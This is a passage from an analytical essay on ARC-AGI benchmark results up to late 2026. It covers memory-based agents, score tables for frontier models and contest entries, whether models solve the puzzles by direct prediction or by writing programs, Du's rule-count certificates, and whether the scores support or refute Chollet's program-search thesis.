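A summary can omit a detail that matters later. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the agent a complete record of what it has seen and done, which it can search with code. Faisal reported that the team won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize 2026 with this approach. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent by the same team that used text searches and Python scripts on its game logs.

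Suppose an agent wants to know whether a refuelling station works more than once. It can write a script that finds every move on which the player stood on a station and prints the energy level before and after. The agent doesn't need to have noticed the pattern while playing, or to reread hundreds of screens.

PRO-LONG scored up to 97.4 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, using far fewer tokens than the strongest earlier system for each model. It scored only 25.7 percent on NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, but that was the best published result at the time. Two of the models Fox and colleagues tested came out after ARC-AGI-3, so they too may have seen the public games.

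PRO-LONG is a memory system, but its agents, given only a minimal prompt, often wrote code to read the board, model the effects of their actions and search for a plan. We therefore can't tell from the score how much of the benefit came from remembering everything and how much from writing programs. The agents' behaviour suggests that a strong model with a full record and a Python interpreter will often build a world model without being told to. This could also have happened in Rodionov's text version.

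### How memory and programs work together

A replay check tests a revised program against the agent's recorded observations, so if the agent has lost its early observations, the check can't detect whether the program contradicts them. An agent therefore needs a record of its history to verify a program, though it can remember that history without writing a program.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much a world model depends on memory. An agent was instructed to write an executable world model, compare its predictions with what happened each turn, and plan with it once it was reliable. The agent scored 50.2 percent with a purpose-built memory system for keeping and finding what it had learned. With the same instructions but ordinary text files, it scored 38.4 percent, slightly below the 41.7 percent of a baseline agent. In this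 test, the instructions to write a world model brought no benefit without the better memory system.

Contest entrants had to solve the same problem on limited hardware. Frieder's agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remained available after its context window filled up. It scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard, and Frieder did not train any weights on the test games.

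A program can also serve as memory, because one general rule can replace many separate observations. Zeng and colleagues tested this in MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms in which players collect gems. After about 20,000 actions, Schema's program had 2,012 lines, while a version of the agent that kept notes in prose had written 6,133 lines. Early in the run, Schema had learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops them or they reach ordinary ground. About 25,000 actions later, after at least 20 rounds of compaction, it came to a new ice maze. It added the room's layout to its program and searched for a route to the gem. It found a 38-move route, and every move went as the program predicted.

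## What ARC-AGI scores show about abstraction

Eight months after ARC-AGI-3 came out, a model had scored full marks on its hidden games, and there was little room left for improvement on the two older sets of grid puzzles. The table lists the results since Chollet published the first puzzles in 2019. ARC Prize tests frontier models, the strongest models from AI companies, on "semi-private" puzzles, which it hides from the public but has to send to the companies' servers. Contest entries run offline on fixed hardware, and their final scores come from private puzzles that no company receives.

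| Type | Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | | |
| Frontier | Mid-2024 | Claude 3.5 | 14% | | |
| Frontier | December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation | | |
| Frontier | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% | |
| Frontier | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | |
| Frontier | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
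| Frontier | September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% standard setup, 99.9% provider's setup |
| Frontier | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% standard, 97.7% provider's |
| Frontier | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% provider's |
| Offline contest | 2020 | Wind | About 20% | | |
| Offline contest | 2024 | The ARChitects | 53.5% | | |
| Offline contest | 2025 | NVARC | | 24.03% | |
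| Offline contest | 2026 | Fields Model | | 91.25% | |
| Offline contest | 2026 | Tufa Labs | | | 72.56% |

The 2026 contest scores and the standard-setup scores for the two November models come from Faisal's account of the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. The provider's setup keeps a model's reasoning between moves.

Ten models on ARC Prize's results list score exactly 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1. The hidden test has 100 puzzles, so each model missed the equivalent of one and a half. Random slips would have produced different totals. The identical scores suggest that one or two puzzles have an ambiguous rule or a faulty answer, and that 98.5 percent is the practical maximum.

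A high score on the ARC-AGI-2 grids doesn't predict a high score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, with 81.7 and 83.9 percent, but they scored 2.55 and 72.44 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The list doesn't include the setup used for each score, so different memory settings may explain some of this gap.

Leaked answers could have raised some scores, since each test sent hidden puzzles to an outside company and the list has 38 sets of results from June to November 2026 alone. ARC Prize requires the companies not to retain the data but accepts that some leakage is possible. Leakage is unlikely to explain the high scores on ARC-AGI-2 in general, because the contest winner, an offline system, scored 91.25 percent on puzzles that had never been sent out.

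### No code on the grid puzzles

The models behind the frontier scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 could not run code, which determines whether the scores count as evidence for direct prediction or for programs. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, a model receives the puzzle and returns a grid, with no agent software around it. ARC Prize doesn't enable code execution by default, and it lists any exception in each model's published settings. It also keeps web search off, because a search could leak the hidden puzzles.

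The policy calls models tested this way "direct input→output predictors", which describes how ARC Prize tests them, not how they reach an answer. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gives a grid, and in that text it can propose a rule, try it on the examples and reject it. The scores therefore reflect written reasoning, which falls between transduction and program induction.

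The length of this reasoning strongly affects scores. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* cites ARC Prize's tests of the open model Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 22.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at low reasoning effort and 42.4 percent at extra-high effort. A model that could produce the answer immediately would not need the extra text. But the text may help by allowing more computation, whether or not it contains a rule.

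Some commentators credited high scores to scaffolding, the software built around the models. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that the startup Poetiq had reached 75 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by running GPT-5.2 inside a reasoning procedure, for under $8 a puzzle. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the first two versions as effectively saturated, largely because of scaffolding. Four months later, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on the hidden puzzles without it. Scaffolding seems to have brought high scores some months sooner, but later models could reach them on their own.

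So a model can get near-perfect scores on these puzzles without an interpreter that runs candidate programs and rejects the failures. Chollet had expected a method built on program search to solve ARC, and the frontier models fit that prediction only if their written reasoning counts as program search.

### The contest winners by route

Contest entries may run code, so whether an entry uses program induction or transduction depends on how its team built it. Wind won in 2020 by searching for programs. The 2024 winners, the ARChitects, predicted grids directly. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, they trained their language model further on each puzzle's demonstrations, then used it to explore possible grids token by token, dropping any partial grid whose probability fell below a cut-off. They ranked the finished grids by the probability the model gave them across rotated and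 reflected views of the puzzle. NVARC won in 2025 with a similar design.

The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, competed as Fields Model and scored 91.25 percent on ARC-AGI-2. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reported that this earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Neither EconoTimes nor Faisal describes Chen's method, so the best offline score can't yet count as evidence for either transduction or program induction.

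More is known about some other leading entries:

- Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest. Its prizewinning entry in June had a language model write and run code between moves. If the final entry kept that design, it belongs with program writing.
- Frieder's agents wrote and tested programs for the grids, and tried out hypotheses about the games in short batches of actions.
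- Fox and colleagues won the paper track with PRO-LONG, whose agents search their own history with code. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which uses the same loop, notes that PRO-LONG's 97.4 percent on the public games is a best-of-two result.

The best documented entries have thus gone from writing programs to filling in grids and back to writing programs. Changes in the available models probably explain this better than any lasting advantage of one method. In 2020, no language model could write a useful program for a puzzle. Trelis found that in 2025 a small model trained to fill in grids did much better on the contest's four graphics cards than one trained to write Python. A year later, teams could fit a strong coding model onto the same cards.

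*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* gives three scores from one team under contest conditions, all on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles:

| Model | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's grid model, 4 billion parameters | Predicts the grid, with test-time training | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Reasons, answers, then writes a Python program and checks it on the demonstrations | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Reasons, with a tool that checks programs | 56.67% |

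The models get larger down the table, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the programs. ARC Prize measured the original Qwen3.8-27B at 42.4 percent with no code and no twelve-hour limit. The team's version, which had time for only one long attempt at each test input, started at 26.81 percent. Better scheduling, some further training and the program check raised its score to 44.03 percent, making up for the shortage of thinking time.

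The check was most useful for the second attempt. When a program reproduced all the demonstrations, its output was usually right, so the team could submit it alongside the model's own answer.

### What a correct grid proves

An ARC-AGI score counts a correct grid as a success even when the solver used the wrong rule, such as "use the highest digit" in the small puzzle where one coloured digit fills the grid.

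Near-perfect scores limit how often a model can be getting answers right with the wrong rule. Suppose a wrong rule still gives the right test grid half the time. A model that misses 40 puzzles in 100 could then be using wrong rules on as many as 80, while one that misses 1.5 could be using them on only about three. The second attempt loosens this limit a little, since a model may submit answers from two rival rules. But the strongest models can't be relying widely on rules that often fail on new inputs.

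The limit doesn't apply to wrong rules that almost never fail on the test grids, like the one about the highest digit. Finding such rules requires evidence beyond the grids. In their 2025 study of ConceptARC, Beger, Yi and colleagues compared the rules that models stated with the ones the puzzles' designers intended. When the grids came as text, the best models gave many correct answers but often explained them by surface features, and their rules captured the intended abstraction considerably less often than people's did. When the grids came as images, the models sometimes stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong. Counting correct grids therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with images.

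Those models are more than a year old, and the rule a model states may not be the one it used. But *PotARCin*, which tested newer models including GPT-5.4, also found that a correct grid was a poor predictor of whether a model could use the rule in other ways.

A fair objection to grading models on "intended" rules is that when two rules fit every example, nothing in the puzzle favours the designer's. A model that picks the other rule has made no mistake in reasoning. Before concluding that a model missed an abstraction, one should check whether the examples required it.

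### Du's certificates

*When Is Program Structure Required?* (Du, 2026) gives a way to prove this for a simple language of text replacements. A program in this language applies its rules in order, and each rule replaces every occurrence of one short string with another.

Take a program with two rules. The first replaces "ex" with "azw", and the second replaces "wa" with "y". It turns "dzexa" into "dzazwa" and then into "dzazy". A puzzle based on this program looks like a test of combining two steps, but the single rule "replace exa with azy" gives the same result. Whether the puzzle really tests two steps depends on the other examples:

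| Input | Output of the two-rule program | Output of the single rule |
|---|---|---|
| dzexa | dzazy | dzazy |
| iiiexa | iiiazy | iiiazy |
| wbawex | wbayzw | wbawex |

The single rule also fits the second example. The third example eliminates it, because "wbawex" doesn't contain "exa", so the rule would wrongly leave it unchanged.

To prove that a puzzle needs two rules, Du has a computer test every possible single rule. Any rule that turns "dzexa" into "dzazy" must replace a string found in "dzexa" with either nothing or a string found in "dzazy". Strings may have at most three letters, so there are 12 candidates for each side of the rule and only 144 rules to try. If none of them fits all the examples and a known two-rule program does, the shortest solution has exactly two rules.

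Du built 120 pairs of puzzles this way. Both puzzles in a pair came from the same two-rule program and shared five of their six examples. The sixth example differed, but Du matched the two versions on features such as length and the number of letters changed. A single rule was enough for only one puzzle in each pair.

| Model | Solved when one rule was enough | Solved when two were required |
|---|---|---|
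| Qwen3-8B | 67 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 52 of 120 | 15 of 120 |

Qwen solved 55 puzzles in the easier version that it failed in the harder one, and every puzzle it solved in the harder version it also solved in the easier one. Most of its successes in the easier version came from the short rule. Of its 67 correct programs, 60 passed every example that the short rule could explain and failed both of the examples Du designed to rule it out. These 60 were sensible answers by the Occam argument, but they make the 67 successes poor evidence of two-step reasoning, even though two-step programs generated the puzzles.

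The puzzles with lower scores also led to somewhat better programs. Du tested each program on two examples that appeared in neither prompt, one of which no short rule could explain. Neither model passed both examples on any of the 120 puzzles when one rule had been enough, but when two had been required, Qwen passed both on 11 and Olmo on 14.

Even then the models rarely recovered the hidden program. On new inputs that triggered both of its rules, their programs agreed with it no more than 6 percent of the time. This is a clear example of the danger of false positives, because the six examples required a two-rule solution but did not determine which one was right.

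The models were small, and Du allowed each only one attempt of up to 8,192 tokens. An attempt that produced no valid program counted as a failure, so part of the drop may come from models running out of tokens. Frontier models might do far better. The ambiguity may also be rare in some benchmarks. When Du checked an archive of 1,008 older replacement puzzles, only 23 had a shorter single-rule solution.

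Nobody has certified the ARC puzzles like this. ARC-AGI-2 excludes puzzles that a brute-force search could solve, and people confirmed that the rest were solvable, but neither step proves how many operations a puzzle requires. A proof would need a fixed language for grid rules. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* comes close to this for its synthetic puzzles, which are based on 12,000 rules in a typed language. The examples in each puzzle had to rule out up to eight of the most similar rules, as well as 12 shortcuts such as cropping the grid or copying a demonstration's output. This is weaker than Du's certificate, because an unchecked rule might still fit the examples.

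### Comparing a model with the best possible guess

A certificate shows what the examples exclude, but several rules usually remain. Du cites work by Ozelim and Zenil (2026) that uses programs of bounded size to provide an exact reference for how good a guess the examples then allow.

The method averages over all the programs that fit the examples, as Solomonoff proposed, but uses a language small enough for a computer to finish the calculation. Its predictions are Bayes-optimal, meaning that no learner with the same prior and examples can do better on average.

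Comparing a model with such a reference helps separate errors of reasoning from bad luck. Suppose that in the toy task with number lists, the programs that return 8 have 70 percent of the remaining probability and those that return 3 have 30 percent. If the hidden rule is "middle position", a learner that answers 8 scores nothing, although it made the best guess available. Over many tasks like this one, the best possible learner would be right 70 percent of the time. A model that scored 50 percent would be using the examples badly. A model that reliably scored 90 percent would have to be using information about the tasks that was not in the prior, perhaps because its training had included similar ones.

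ARC has no such reference, because nobody can list every rule a designer might think of or say how likely each one is. This affects how to interpret scores of 95 percent and above. People can solve the puzzles, so the examples must be sufficient for someone with the right prior. Models with these scores evidently have a prior that suits the puzzles very well, though where they got it is a separate question.

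### Overfitting through knowledge

The usual sign of overfitting is a lower score on hidden puzzles than on public ones. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gave both for several systems in 2024, all on ARC-AGI-1:

| System | Public puzzles | Semi-private puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's program search with GPT-4o | 42% | 43% |
| Wind's 2020 solver | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5, answering directly | 21% | 14% |
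| GPT-4o, answering directly | 9% | 5% |

Wind's solver wasn't trained on text, so it can't have memorised answers from the internet. ARC Prize says the public puzzles in this version are easier, which may account for some of the drop. But Greenblatt's search did just as well on the hidden puzzles, so they were probably not twice as hard. More likely, Wind's hand-made functions suited the public puzzles better. GPT-4o's drop, from nine puzzles in a hundred to five, could be chance.

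A small gap doesn't prove that a model is generalising, either. ARC Prize watches for a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private puzzles have leaked, since a model that had seen both sets would do equally well on them.

In its analysis of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize described a kind of overfitting that this comparison would miss. The test prompt gives each grid as digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think, while reasoning about an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, and suspected that this was helping models with the puzzles, though it could not say by how much.

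This kind of knowledge can help as much on hidden puzzles as on public ones, even if the model has never seen the hidden answers. A model that recognises the format can favour rules about objects, symmetries and counting and ignore countless others. If this raised the prior probability of the right rule from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8, the examples would need to supply only three bits instead of ten. In Chollet's formula, this gain would count as priors and experience, so the higher score would not mean the model was more intelligent by his definition.

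The colour names show that the model knew about ARC, but not that this knowledge produced the right answers. People who take the test also know about grids and symmetry, as the puzzles assume. One could measure the effect of knowing ARC by testing models on puzzles with equally simple rules in a format they had never seen.

### Refuted, confirmed or untested?

Language models without an interpreter now solve nearly all of the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. This refutes the most concrete version of Chollet's claim about program search, that developers must build the search around the network. It refutes the broader claim only if the hidden puzzles were new to the models and the models were not composing programs in their reasoning.

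Supporters of Chollet can say that the models succeeded by doing what he recommended. The models started to do well when they began to write out long reasoning, and many of the strongest offline entries write and test code. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, which kept track of the ARC-AGI-3 games in its own shorthand, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Because each move gives the model more experience of the game, this is impressive evidence that it learns efficiently within a game. The evidence that the shorthand worked as a program is weaker, since no one has shown that changing a rule in it would change the model's moves accordingly. Until someone does, calling the reasoning a program is an unconfirmed interpretation of the success.

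The scores may also not test Chollet's thesis at all. His claim is about learning from little data, and the leaderboards don't control how much data a model has had. ARC Prize limits what a submission may spend during the test, but not the computing power used to train the underlying models. One model could have had a hundred times as much relevant experience as another and both could score 95 percent, yet their ratings under the 2019 formula would be very different.

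Results from systems with restricted training data give some support to this view, because those systems still score far below 100 percent. mvakde likewise calls ARC "still unsaturated" for data efficiency, leaving aside language models and methods that depend on large amounts of synthetic data or human-designed biases. The best of these restricted results favours direct prediction. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) reports that VARC, the network that treats puzzles as images, was trained on ARC data alone and reached 60.4 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with test-time training. That is about the average human score, achieved without any explicit program. On ARC-AGI-2, Case and Danger's program search did better than small networks like TRM, but it used hand-written pattern-matchers. Neither approach has a clear lead when systems can't draw on large amounts of outside data.

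Chollet suspected that developers could beat ARC by generating huge numbers of similar puzzles. One moderate-scale attempt at this failed. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes adding 95,993 synthetic puzzles to the training of NVARC's grid model, which then scored 28.61 percent. The version trained further on 1,920 real tasks alone averaged 33.06 percent. However, the grid model had already trained on millions of synthetic examples, and the new puzzles looked unlike real ones. Their grids were about twice as large, and the output had the same shape as the input in only 10 percent of examples, compared with 70 percent in ARC-AGI-2. The result shows that adding more puzzles isn't enough by itself, but it is weak evidence about what a large company could achieve with better ones.

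ARC-AGI-3 was a rough test of whether high scores on the grids came from a general ability to learn new rules. If they had, one would expect that ability to carry over to simple games. Instead the best model scored 0.5 percent at the launch in March 2026, and by September, after new models had come out, the top score was 99.9 percent. This looks like what one would expect if models needed training on a new kind of task before they could do it. But the low scores partly reflected the test setup, since OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by changing only its memory settings. The games also require exploration and planning, which the grids do not, so a model could be good at finding rules and still fail at the games.

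The view that the thesis is still untested seems to me the hardest of these readings to dismiss on efficiency, but it can become an excuse.

If critics can attribute every success to training data that nobody has inspected, no score could count against Chollet's argument. The same objection would weaken the results that support him, since the coding models that write programs for ARC had the same kind of training. A fair test would fix the data and the computing budget, vary only whether the system uses transduction or program induction, and use puzzles in a format that no one had published when training ended.

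ARC-AGI-4 will give ARC Prize another chance to run part of that test. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones. The earliest scores will be the most informative, since they will come from models that finished training before anyone outside ARC Prize had seen the tasks, provided that ARC Prize tests the models with their memory intact.
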